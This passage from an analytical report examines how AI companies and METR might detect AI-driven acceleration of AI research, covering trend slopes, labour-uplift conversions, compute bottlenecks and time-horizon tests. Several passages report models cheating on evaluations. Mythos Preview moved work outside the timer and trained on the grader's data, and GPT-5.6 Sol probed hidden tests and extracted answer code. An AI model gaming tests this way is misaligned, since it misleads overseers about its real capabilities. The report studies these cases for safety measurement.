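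Anthropic also surveyed 18 people. One thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the tools around it. According to Todd, nobody had thought this possible for Opus 4.6. Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as they had at the previous release, but it did not do so this time. It described the results as consistent with a model that falls short of an entry-level researcher. Zvi objected that this is the wrong test, because a result can be consistent with a conclusion without supporting it. He thought the evidence had been enough to rule out Opus 4.6 as an entry-level replacement, but was not enough to settle the question for Mythos Preview.

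A model might also meet the threshold without replacing researchers, by dramatically speeding up research through a few narrow skills. Anthropic considered this unlikely because so much talent and computing power already goes into improving models. It thought a dramatic effect would require either very broad abilities or extreme ability in a core area of research, which it expected its staff to notice. In the system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic acknowledged that examples of a model's shortcomings address only one of the two criteria and don't establish that the company is below the threshold, because a model with major weaknesses might still be dramatically accelerating research. To assess that possibility, Anthropic had to rely on its explanation of the bend, most of which outsiders could not check.

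Anthropic concluded "with less confidence than for any prior model" that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold. Zvi thought the company was probably right, but he was less sure than he wanted to be. He considered the drop in confidence important in itself because a mistake would be so serious.

### What the next models showed

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview and conceded that Opus 4.7 was the weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). In the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic fitted a straight line to its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 and found a slope of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above this line, within the usual scatter. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at that rate.

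The old line was already fairly steep, with a slope close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI found for reasoning models across the industry, although the two scales are not strictly comparable. A doubling at Anthropic would therefore have come on top of the 2024 speed-up.

Zvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took the result as a sign that Mythos Preview was above trend because of its size. Todd had suggested something similar, noting that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much as its predecessor, which points to a model about five times as large. Opus 4.7's place on the trend line fits this explanation, because a better general method for improving models might also have helped a smaller model released nine days later. Anthropic credits the gains to human research advances that it has not described. The Opus 4.7 result suggests that these advances helped mainly with very large models, that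 they came too late for Opus 4.7, or that size explains more of the jump than Anthropic's account implies.

Opus 4.7 is much weaker evidence about whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for only seven weeks when Opus 4.7 came out. Opus 4.7 would probably have been near the old trend line even if Mythos Preview was speeding up research a lot, as long as the speedup had not yet reached a finished model.

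Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May, three months after Mythos Preview entered internal use, so it is a slightly better test. Anthropic scored it at 155.5, compared with 154.1 for Opus 4.7 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview. A gain of 1.4 points in six weeks is about 12 points a year, close to the old slope. But Anthropic based these scores on only 11 evaluations, down from 25 for earlier launches, and an error of one point would be enough to change that conclusion.

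The trend line includes only models that set a new record. Anthropic's two most recent models did not, so they did not affect the slope ratio. The company reported in May that the ratios were the same as in April, even though both models had come out close to the old trend. If it had stayed on that trend, no new model would have beaten Mythos Preview's score until September, and the ratio would have stayed between 1.86 and 4.3 for five months without reflecting any new data.

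Outside analysts also disagreed about whether there had been a break. Todd found that Mythos Preview made about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own index. Outside estimates placed it on trend on Epoch's public index, and Todd thought even these were slightly too high, because Anthropic had anchored its scale to a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet than Epoch had. His best guess was that Anthropic's index has more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself. He trusted that index more for judging whether there had been a break, since those skills matter most for a feedback loop.

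A reader of Todd's post offered a simpler explanation. Both analyses used Anthropic's scores, and the public-index version only converted them to compare Mythos Preview with models from OpenAI and Google. If so, Mythos Preview could be far above Anthropic's earlier models and still be about where the industry's best models were heading. Anthropic would then have been catching up with its competitors, one of the explanations Todd had favoured. METR's time horizons could not settle the matter, because Todd estimated from the index that Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon would be around 40 hours, and the longest task in METR's test suite takes 30 hours.

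Anthropic's comparisons all depended on the old trend line being a fair baseline. If the pace had already risen by Opus 4.5, the line Anthropic used to judge Opus 4.7 included two models from the faster period, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so later models would have looked closer to the old trend than they were.

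## Working out how much of an acceleration is due to AI

When Anthropic's capability scores began rising faster in April 2026, the company attributed the gains to human research, mostly on evidence that outsiders could not examine. Any company that sees progress speed up has to work out whether AI is the cause, because acceleration thresholds concern progress that AI has sped up. It can try to rule out other causes, or it can estimate how much faster AI makes its researchers and calculate how much that should increase the pace of progress. The calculation doesn't require finished models, so it could give an earlier warning, but published versions differ about sevenfold on how much help from AI would double the pace.

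### Rival causes

Anthropic does not want hiring, better tools or more compute alone to trigger its threshold, because acceleration from these causes develops differently from acceleration caused by AI. A company that doubles its pace by buying chips has to keep buying them at the higher rate to sustain that pace, and a human discovery usually raises scores once. If AI is the cause, each better model helps build the next one faster, and the pace can keep rising without anyone deciding to increase it.

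Each cause also leaves its own evidence, most of it in the company's internal records.

| Possible cause | What the data would show | Evidence that could separate it from AI |
|---|---|---|
| More training compute | Larger training runs | Records of the compute behind each model |
| More experiment compute | Researchers testing more ideas at once | How the company divides its chips between research, training and customers |
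| Hiring | More staff, each as productive as before | Headcount, and the dates when new teams started work |
| New training data | Gains mostly in the skills that the data cover | Scores by subject; the same training method with and without the new data |
| A human discovery | One jump, then the old slope | Interviews, dated documents and the next few models |

Growth in training compute is the easiest other cause to check. In Anthropic's worked example, compute would have to grow 27-fold a year instead of threefold to double the pace on its own, which nobody inside the company would miss. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that when METR reviewed Anthropic in the autumn, it was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

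Hiring is also unlikely to explain the whole acceleration. Anthropic expects that doubling the pace of research through hiring alone would take far more than twice the staff.

The effect of human discoveries is harder to separate from the effect of AI, because AI may have contributed to them. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had sometimes only carried out a person's plan, so in those cases the idea came from the person. But the threshold depends on whether research would have moved as fast without AI, and a model can speed up research by making people's ideas easier to test, even if it contributes no ideas.

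### The delay that attribution adds

A company that hasn't kept the right records all along starts looking for causes only after it suspects an acceleration, which adds to the detection delay. Some of the evidence also takes time to become clear. Anthropic notes that it becomes more confident about the size of a research contribution over time, which is one reason the early claims of breakthroughs by Mythos Preview shrank.

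The shape of the acceleration also helps identify its cause, but only once there are later models to measure. The extra speed from a human discovery should fade, while the extra speed from AI should grow as the models improve. With a new record every two months, waiting for two or three more models would take four to six months.

METR's review gives some idea of how long an outside investigation takes. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. In the 12 weeks from the start of that work to publication, a company moving at double speed makes nearly six months of progress at the old rate. Attribution took up only part of that time, because METR also had to measure the pace itself.

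METR had extensive evidence, including the training compute used in each domain, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up and interviews with staff, according to its list quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It was still very uncertain about its estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative, so outsiders can't redo the attribution.

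### From faster researchers to faster progress

The usual calculation has two steps. It begins with the total pace of progress, which comes partly from training compute and partly from software, meaning better algorithms and training methods. Call software's normal share of progress s. If software progress runs k times as fast as before and training compute grows as it always has, then

total pace = (1 − s) + s × k

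where 1 is the normal pace. Setting the total to 2 and solving for k gives

k = 1 + 1/s

If software supplies half of AI progress, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, as in Anthropic's example. If software supplies two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough.

The next step is to work out what would make software progress run k times as fast. Researchers need ideas and code, and they need computing power to test them. Economists often combine two such inputs in a Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies them together after raising each to a power that reflects its importance:

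software pace = L^a × C^(1 − a)

L is the labour uplift and C is the amount of experiment compute, both relative to what the company would otherwise have had. The weight a lies between 0 and 1. If L and C both double, the software pace doubles. If only L rises, the software pace rises by L^a, so a speed-up of k requires

L = k^(1/a)

If software accounts for half of progress and the weight is 0.5, the required uplift is 3², or 9x. With a weight of 0.3, it is 3 to the power of 3.33, or about 39x. The table gives the results for a range of weights, along with the pace that a 4x uplift would produce.

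| Labour weight a | Uplift needed to double the pace: software is half of progress | Uplift needed: software is two-thirds | Pace at a 4x uplift: software is half | Pace at a 4x uplift: software is two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.8x | 3.7x | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 0.55 | 7.4x | 5.3x | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 9x | 6.3x | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 39x | 21x | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The labour weight matters much more than software's share, and nobody has measured it well.

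### Three published conversions

Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card puts the doubling point at around 40x, roughly ten times the 4x that its staff had reported. The model above would give almost the same figure with a software share of a half and a labour weight of 0.3, but Anthropic may have used a different method.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt responded with a labour weight of 0.55 and a software share of two-thirds. On these figures, a 4x productivity uplift makes software progress about 2.15 times as fast and total progress about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the speed of total progress would take an uplift of about 5.3x. He says the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group with a similar model, would put this at around 8x. He is unsure of his weights and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible.

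Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled to how much faster the researchers must have become. She is at METR but did not take part in its review. She estimated that software progress would have to be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widened this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain. She gave labour and experiment compute equal weight, so she squared this range to get an uplift of 4 to 9x at the start of the acceleration. She put the uplift needed by November at about 10x.

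| Conversion | Software's share of progress | Labour weight | Uplift needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Not published | Not published | About 40x |
| Redwood Research | Two-thirds | 0.55 | About 5.3x |
| Cotra | Half to two-thirds, judging by her software speed-up | 0.5 | 4 to 9x at the start, about 10x after several months |

Redwood Research and Cotra differ little, and mostly because Cotra allows for research getting harder over time. The gap between them and Anthropic is much wider. Part of it may come from the meaning of "uplift". Greenblatt's formula needs what he calls serial labour acceleration, which is how much faster everyone would have to work, at everything from coding to meetings, to match the help they get from AI. He distinguishes this from several other quantities that people might have in mind when they report a 4x gain:

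- **Parallel uplift** is how many times more staff of the same quality the company would need to match the help. Ten times the people get much less than ten times as much done, so a parallel 4x is worth less than a serial 4x.
- **Uplift on current work** is how much longer this week's tasks would have taken without AI. This figure runs high, because people take on tasks that they would never have bothered with before.
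- **AI's share of the work**, such as the fraction of code that AI writes, is hard to convert into a speed-up at all.

If Anthropic's 4x was closer to uplift on current work, both sides could be right. Staff might have to report 40x on that measure before they were actually working five times as fast. Greenblatt accepted this possibility but wanted Anthropic to make it explicit. He thought that if the company meant serial uplift, 40x would yield far more than a doubling.

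His own guess for the serial uplift at the time was about 1.55x, which by his formula means a total pace of about 1.2 times normal. If he had believed the serial uplift was 4x, he would have halved the time he expects before AI matches people at AI research, from five years to two and a half. He and Anthropic agreed that the pace had not doubled, but for different reasons. He thought the researchers' speed-up was much smaller than reported, while Anthropic thought even a large speed-up would have little effect on the total pace.

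Staff surveys cannot establish how much of an acceleration is due to AI. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that covers automated research, and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also had evidence from an early 2025 trial in which experienced software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The gap would probably differ with later models and more practice, but the trial shows that people can misjudge even the direction of the effect.

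### Why a doubled pace takes more and more uplift

Research gets harder over time because people tend to find the easy improvements first. A company normally compensates by adding staff and compute every year. If its research runs at double speed, it uses up the easy improvements faster than the added staff and compute can offset, so AI has to make up a growing shortfall to sustain that speed.

Redwood Research's weights can show the size of this effect. If experiment compute triples every year and has a weight of 0.45, it increases total research effort about 1.6-fold a year. Suppose that, leaving hiring aside, software progress needed this much growth in effort just to keep its old pace. Once the total pace has doubled, software progress is 2.5 times as fast, so after six months the company has made 15 months' worth of normal software progress with only six months' worth of compute growth.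 To make up for the missing nine months of compute growth, research effort has to be about 1.45 times higher still, or 3.6 times the normal level in total. This requires a labour uplift of 3.6 to the power of 1/0.55, or about 10x.

| Time at the doubled pace | Labour uplift needed to keep it up |
|---|---|
| Start | 5.3x |
| Six months | About 10x |
| One year | About 20x |

This is close to Cotra's figure for November, which she considers very uncertain. She notes that it "lines up surprisingly well" with informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 12x. The match adds little confidence, because METR considered those polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae.

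In this example the uplift has to double every six months to hold the pace steady. If it stopped growing, progress would slow towards its old rate. Whether each generation of models can double the uplift again depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. A brief doubling of the pace is therefore much weaker evidence of a loop than one that lasts a year, though it could meet Anthropic's threshold, which sets no minimum duration.

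### Estimating uplift from the volume of code

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate the uplift without using self-reported productivity. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day to its codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, and Kwa asked how much more research this implied. His note gives his own opinion, and he mentions that some of his colleagues disagree with it.

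Kwa used the Cobb-Douglas function again, but the two inputs were now coding and everything else researchers do, such as thinking, writing and communicating. The weight on coding is the share of their time researchers spent on it before AI. He set this at half, which is about the median of what people he asks find reasonable. He also assumed that AI gives no help outside coding and that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Eight times the code then gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8x.

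An obvious objection is that extra code might be of little use if researchers can't think any faster. Kwa's answer is that the volume of code limits how severe this problem can be:

- If code is worth little without other work, researchers should spend less time on it. To produce eight times the code in a third of their former coding time, they would have to write it about 23 times as fast. That would free so much time for other work that the uplift would still be about 2.75x.
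- If code can easily replace other work, they should spend nearly all their time on it. They would then need to write code only about four times as fast, and the uplift would be about 3.1x.
- If other work were a strict bottleneck, code output could never more than double, which contradicts the eightfold rise.

The estimate barely changes because of a mathematical coincidence, and it would vary more for an increase much larger or smaller than eightfold. When Kwa allowed AI to speed up routine code more than critical code, the estimate fell to between 2.3x and 2.7x.

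The weaker assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as before. AI may write longer code for the same function. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.8 lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2x. He doubts that longer code explains much more than that, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level, and the figure then rose to 5.8 times in early 2026 and later to eight times.

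People may also produce code that hardly matters, such as a web page for viewing their own experiments, or write more code because coding has become more fun. One reader replied to Kwa that easier coding lets people test more product ideas, but good ones turn up about as often as before. If research ideas work the same way, extra code would add much less than the formula predicts.

Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5x from coding alone. He thinks an uplift below 2x is possible but unlikely. The estimate could also be too low, since even a 1.3x speed-up in other work would raise his basic result from 2.8x to 3.2x.

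He then used Redwood Research's labour weight to estimate that a 2.8x uplift makes research run 1.77 times as fast, and that doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5x. These figures cover only software. If training compute supplies a third of progress, a 2.8x uplift gives a total pace of about 1.5 times normal, and the uplift needed to double the pace goes back to 5.3x. Anthropic's threshold should be compared with the 5.3x figure because it concerns total capabilities.

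### One uplift figure, two readings

A company can estimate labour uplift while its staff are using a new model, before that model has helped to produce another one, which would avoid the one-generation delay that affects the slope ratio. But the warning is reliable only if the company converts uplift into the pace of progress accurately. At an uplift of 4x, the pace is 2.1 times normal if labour has a weight of 0.7 and software supplies two-thirds of progress, but about 1.3 times normal if the weight is 0.3 and software supplies half. With the same survey results, one company could therefore report that it had crossed the threshold and another that it was well below it.

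Uplift would have to rise about sevenfold to get from Redwood Research's doubling point to 39x. Anthropic's staff reported roughly a threefold rise between the spring and autumn of 2026. If uplift did grow that fast, the two doubling points would be about a year apart, and a company that relied on the higher one when the lower one was correct would raise the alarm about a year late.

Errors in the uplift also matter. On Redwood Research's weights, a reported uplift of 4x that could be wrong by a factor of two either way corresponds to a pace between 1.3 and 2.4 times normal, so the company can't tell which side of the threshold it is on. To reach OpenAI's fivefold lagging indicator, software progress would have to be seven times as fast, which takes an uplift of about 34x, but Greenblatt trusts his formula only for changes of less than about 30x.

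### Sharing the credit with compute

All these conversions assume that AI doesn't change how much compute goes to experiments. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions this assumption. If AI makes researchers several times as productive, each unit of compute they use becomes more valuable, so the company has a strong incentive to give them more. He calculates that counting this extra compute lowers AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half.

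Labour's share of an acceleration is hard to determine when compute is growing too. If labour uplift and experiment compute both rise fourfold, Redwood Research's weights imply that software progress runs four times as fast, a gain of three times the normal pace. With the extra labour alone, the pace would be 2.1 times normal, so labour seems to account for 38% of the gain. With the extra compute alone, the pace would be 1.9 times normal, which suggests that labour accounts for 71%. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the two inputs multiply each other, so part of the gain exists only because both rose.

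An estimate of AI's share of the acceleration might not settle whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold, because the policy requires only that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The estimate matters more for working out how a company or government could respond. If the extra compute is essential, limiting it would slow the acceleration, which is why Tadepalli thinks his result favours rules that restrict research compute.

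### How strongly compute limits research

The labour weight reflects how much compute limits research. A low weight means that researchers mostly wait for experiments, so speeding up their work achieves little. In the extreme case, where half of every project is spent waiting, even infinitely fast researchers could only halve its duration. Software progress could then at most double in speed without more compute, and AI could not double the total pace by speeding up labour alone.

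Several arguments favour a strong compute bottleneck, besides the need to test promising ideas at scale. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, note that computing power kept growing throughout the period covered by the historical record. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from larger experiments, and each increase in scale may have opened up a new set of easy discoveries. With a fixed amount of hardware, progress from both sources would stop. Useful experiments may also have to grow with the best models, since tests on a very small model may reveal little about a very large one.

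Eth and Davidson also give reasons to expect compute to be a weaker bottleneck. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same chips. Small experiments can be informative about large models. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. With plentiful AI labour, labs could find bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. Researchers could also turn to work that needs less compute, such as improving the tools around a model.

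These workarounds have drawbacks, so Eth and Davidson lower their estimate of *r* to between about 0.5 and 2 when hardware is fixed, which means the loop could either fade out or accelerate. They put the chance of a software-driven explosion under these conditions at 30% to 60%.

Training time is a separate limit. Eth and Davidson think it would probably delay a runaway loop rather than prevent it, because a company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten the runs. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes three-quarters as long as the one before, any number of successive runs would fit into eight months. If each takes nine-tenths as long, they would fit into 20 months. But shortening the runs leaves less of the efficiency gains for improving capability, and the loop continues only if *r* remains high enough to compensate.

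Kwa's result on code suggests that coding and other kinds of research work can partly replace each other. It does not suggest that either can replace compute, so it does not help to choose a labour weight. Infobae reported that METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and found no evidence of any that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But METR changed its view several times during the review and had little confidence in the conclusion, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

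Compute is also unlikely to stay fixed. Kwa works through a case in which Anthropic's compute grows eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reaches 3.5x. On Redwood Research's weights, counting only the uplift would give a doubling in the speed of software research. The extra compute would multiply that by another 2.5, for a total of about five times, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

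## Tests of research skill as early signs

A company can test a model's research skills during training or as soon as it finishes, earlier than it can estimate labour uplift or measure a slope ratio. If the model can't do the tasks that make up AI research, it probably can't speed that research up much, and the company can start using it with less worry about the acceleration threshold.

### What a test needs to give a warning

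Failing a rule-out test shows that a model lacks an ability it would need to reach the threshold. Passing proves little, because research also takes abilities that the test leaves out, such as choosing a question worth answering.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model can double the pace of progress. A model with that ability would pass the company's research tests 99% of the time, and a model without it would pass 30% of the time. If the new model fails, the chance that it can double the pace drops to about 0.4%. If it passes, the chance rises to about 45%. Once even models far below the threshold pass 99% of the time, a pass leaves the estimate at 20%.

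A model's failure on a test of research skill is also weaker evidence against acceleration if the model can speed up research despite its weaknesses. METR thought Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had missed this possibility.

To serve as a leading indicator, a test score has to change before the pace of progress does, and by a fairly predictable interval. A company can plan its safeguards if it knows that models pass a test about six months before the pace doubles, but not if the interval could be anything from one month to two years. The test also has to separate models that are close to the threshold from those that are not. These requirements conflict, because models all pass an easy test early, after which it no longer separates them, while a model may pass a hard test only after it has begun to speed up research. Setting marks at several levels of difficulty helps, and Anthropic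 did this in its own tests.

### Anthropic's research tasks

Anthropic's suite gives a model pieces of AI research and engineering to carry out, and a computer scores the results. For several tasks, the company estimated how long a skilled person would need to reach a given score. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic published these results for three models:

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Equivalent human time |
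|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy calculation on a chip | 252x | 190x (427x with experimental tools) | 399x | 4x: 1 hour; 200x: 8 hours; 300x: 40 hours |
| Forecast a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 | Below 5.3: 40 hours |
| Speed up code that trains a small AI model | 16.5x | 34x | 52x | 4x: 4 to 8 hours |
| Train a four-legged robot by reinforcement learning (score) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 12: 4 hours |
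| Write a compiler, which translates code into machine instructions (tests passed) | 69% | 66% | 77% | 90%: 40 hours |
| A second internal suite | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 | No time given; the threshold is 0.6 |

The training-code task shows how quickly a test can stop being useful. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, just short of the 4x mark. Opus 4.5 reached about 16x six months later, and Mythos Preview reached 52x five months after that. The score was still rising, but Anthropic had no estimate of how much research ability a 52x speed-up represents, except that it is far more than a person achieves in a day.

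Anthropic concluded that the suite of research tests "no longer provides evidence" that its models are short of the threshold. The models before Mythos Preview had already passed almost all the marks, though Anthropic did not think they came close to doubling the pace of progress. Any new model could therefore be expected to pass, and Anthropic kept reporting the scores only to compare models.

Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview exceeds top human performance on all the tasks but cleared the 40-hour marks on only two-thirds of them. Three tasks have such a mark, and Mythos Preview missed it on the compiler. Anthropic could have argued from this miss that the model had not crossed the threshold, but the argument would have been weak, because an AI system could speed up research a great deal without ever writing a compiler.

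A failure also rules out an ability only if the testers got the model's best performance. On the kernel task, Opus 4.6 scored 190x with Anthropic's standard tools, just below the 8-hour mark, and 427x with experimental ones, well above the 40-hour mark. Anthropic also found a bug that had limited its models to 200,000 tokens (pieces of words) at a time, even those that could handle a million, so it had to retest Opus 4.6. The table shows the retest scores. Even so, Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5 on three of the six tasks with standard tools, so a single task is a poor guide to how models rank.

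Mythos Preview also cheated in two ways that Anthropic had not seen before in these tests. In the training-code task, it moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed part of the program, so the timer measured little more than the time taken to look up the answer. In the forecasting task, it found the grader's scoring data and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic removed the runs its checks flagged, and people reviewed every run that produced a top score.

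Unnoticed cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, which leads to a false alarm in a rule-out test. Discarding the runs in which a model cheated, or counting them as failures, can cause the more dangerous error of underestimating the model, because it might have been able to solve those tasks honestly.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR avoids depending on any one task by combining many of them into a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with its results, describes the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR hires skilled people to do most of the tasks, averages their times, and then has a model attempt each task six times. It fits a curve to the results:

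chance of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, but difficulty is now measured by how long the task takes a person. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. If β is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of 3-hour tasks and 33% of 24-hour tasks.

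A model's chance of solving a particular task as long as its horizon can be far from even. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

A short time horizon can rule out a model's ability to do research on its own. GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, which was too short for it to run a research project. The growth rate of the horizon instead measures how fast models are improving, so a change in it shows up late for the same reasons as a change in the slope of a capability index.

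METR (2026) reported in January that the time horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Part of this apparent acceleration came from METR's recent enlargement of its test suite from 170 to 228 tasks. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made progress look faster although the models had not changed.

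### Where the measurement stops working

METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. The Decoder reports that only five tasks take 16 hours or more. METR could therefore say that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, but not how much longer it was.

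Horizon estimates become unstable before they reach the limit. METR (2026) examined this in March with Opus 4.6, whose horizon was just under 12 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut it to 7 hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model had done very well on a few research-engineering tasks among them. METR also recalculated the horizon as if Opus 4.6 had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. This hypothetical improvement lowered the horizon to nine hours, because perfect scores on short tasks make the fitted curve steeper, so it drops to 50% at a shorter task length.

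METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans are also uncertain. About 80% are within a factor of four of the true length, and correcting for this noise might lower the best models' time horizons by around 30%. A separate error in the fitting method raised recent models' horizons by up to 20% until METR corrected it in early March.

METR (2026) described how wide its error bars are in a January note on the method's limitations. It had first estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The enlarged task suite narrowed the interval to between about 3 and 12 hours, but even that range covers two doublings, or around six months of progress if the horizon doubles every 89 days. Errors this large would also affect any rule that requires a company to stop at a set time horizon.

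Cheating can cause a much bigger error. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same tools. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. The horizon depends on how METR counts these attempts:

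| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The lowest and highest values are more than four and a half doublings apart, which is over a year of progress at the January rate. METR did not consider any of them robust. Counting an attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly. Discarding the attempts leaves several of the longest tasks with no data.

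METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This evidence is reasonable as long as the trend holds, but an acceleration would be a departure from the trend, so the evidence can do little to rule one out.

Outsiders also get the results late. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model, and it can test only some models. It added Mythos Preview to its public results on 8 May 2026, more than ten weeks after Anthropic's staff had started to use the model. By mid-August it had added no other models, and Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 still had no published time horizon.

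In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new results on the AI R&D abilities of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warned that these abilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR has added much longer tasks, and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks that models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

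That is no faster than the 89 days METR reported in January, though the comparison is rough because the two suites differ. These figures do not clearly show the roughly doubled pace that METR found inside Anthropic. One likely reason is that METR's public results leave out unreleased models. Infobae reported that including them raised the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9 times.

### Tests closer to real research

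Even an accurate horizon would leave out much of what researchers do. METR's tasks are self-contained, a computer can score them, and they resemble the work of a new hire who knows nothing about the project. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in practice, because OpenAI's measurements of its own research work rose much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies.

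CORE-Bench tests one research skill, reproducing a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark 15 months later, according to Anthropic. Much original research requires this skill, but the published paper already supplies the question, the method and the answer.

An outside tester gave Mythos Preview a machine-learning problem whose solution had never been made public. Solving it took five key insights. Opus 4.6 found two and Mythos Preview found four. Based on people's attempts at a simpler version, the tester estimated that an experienced research engineer would need between several days and a week to find, build and test what Mythos Preview discovered. The researchers who developed the problem considered these genuine insights.

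Mythos Preview missed the fifth insight partly because it judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. It also ran short of time, so it might have found the insight with more. The test has only five insights, so the next model could reach the top score. The testers also warned that the task may be unusually easy to automate, since it has a clear goal, fast feedback and few links to other code.

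In April 2026, Anthropic gave a team of AI agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, ran the experiments and shared what they found. Anthropic scored performance on a scale from 0%, what the weak supervisor achieves alone, to 100%, what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute.

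This is strong evidence that agents can carry out a whole research project when progress can be measured by a number. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Optimising for a score often produces methods that do very well on that score and less well elsewhere.

Anthropic also tried to test research judgment. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive direction, showed each model the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the AI or the human had suggested the better step. Opus 4.5's suggestions were judged better than the human's 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

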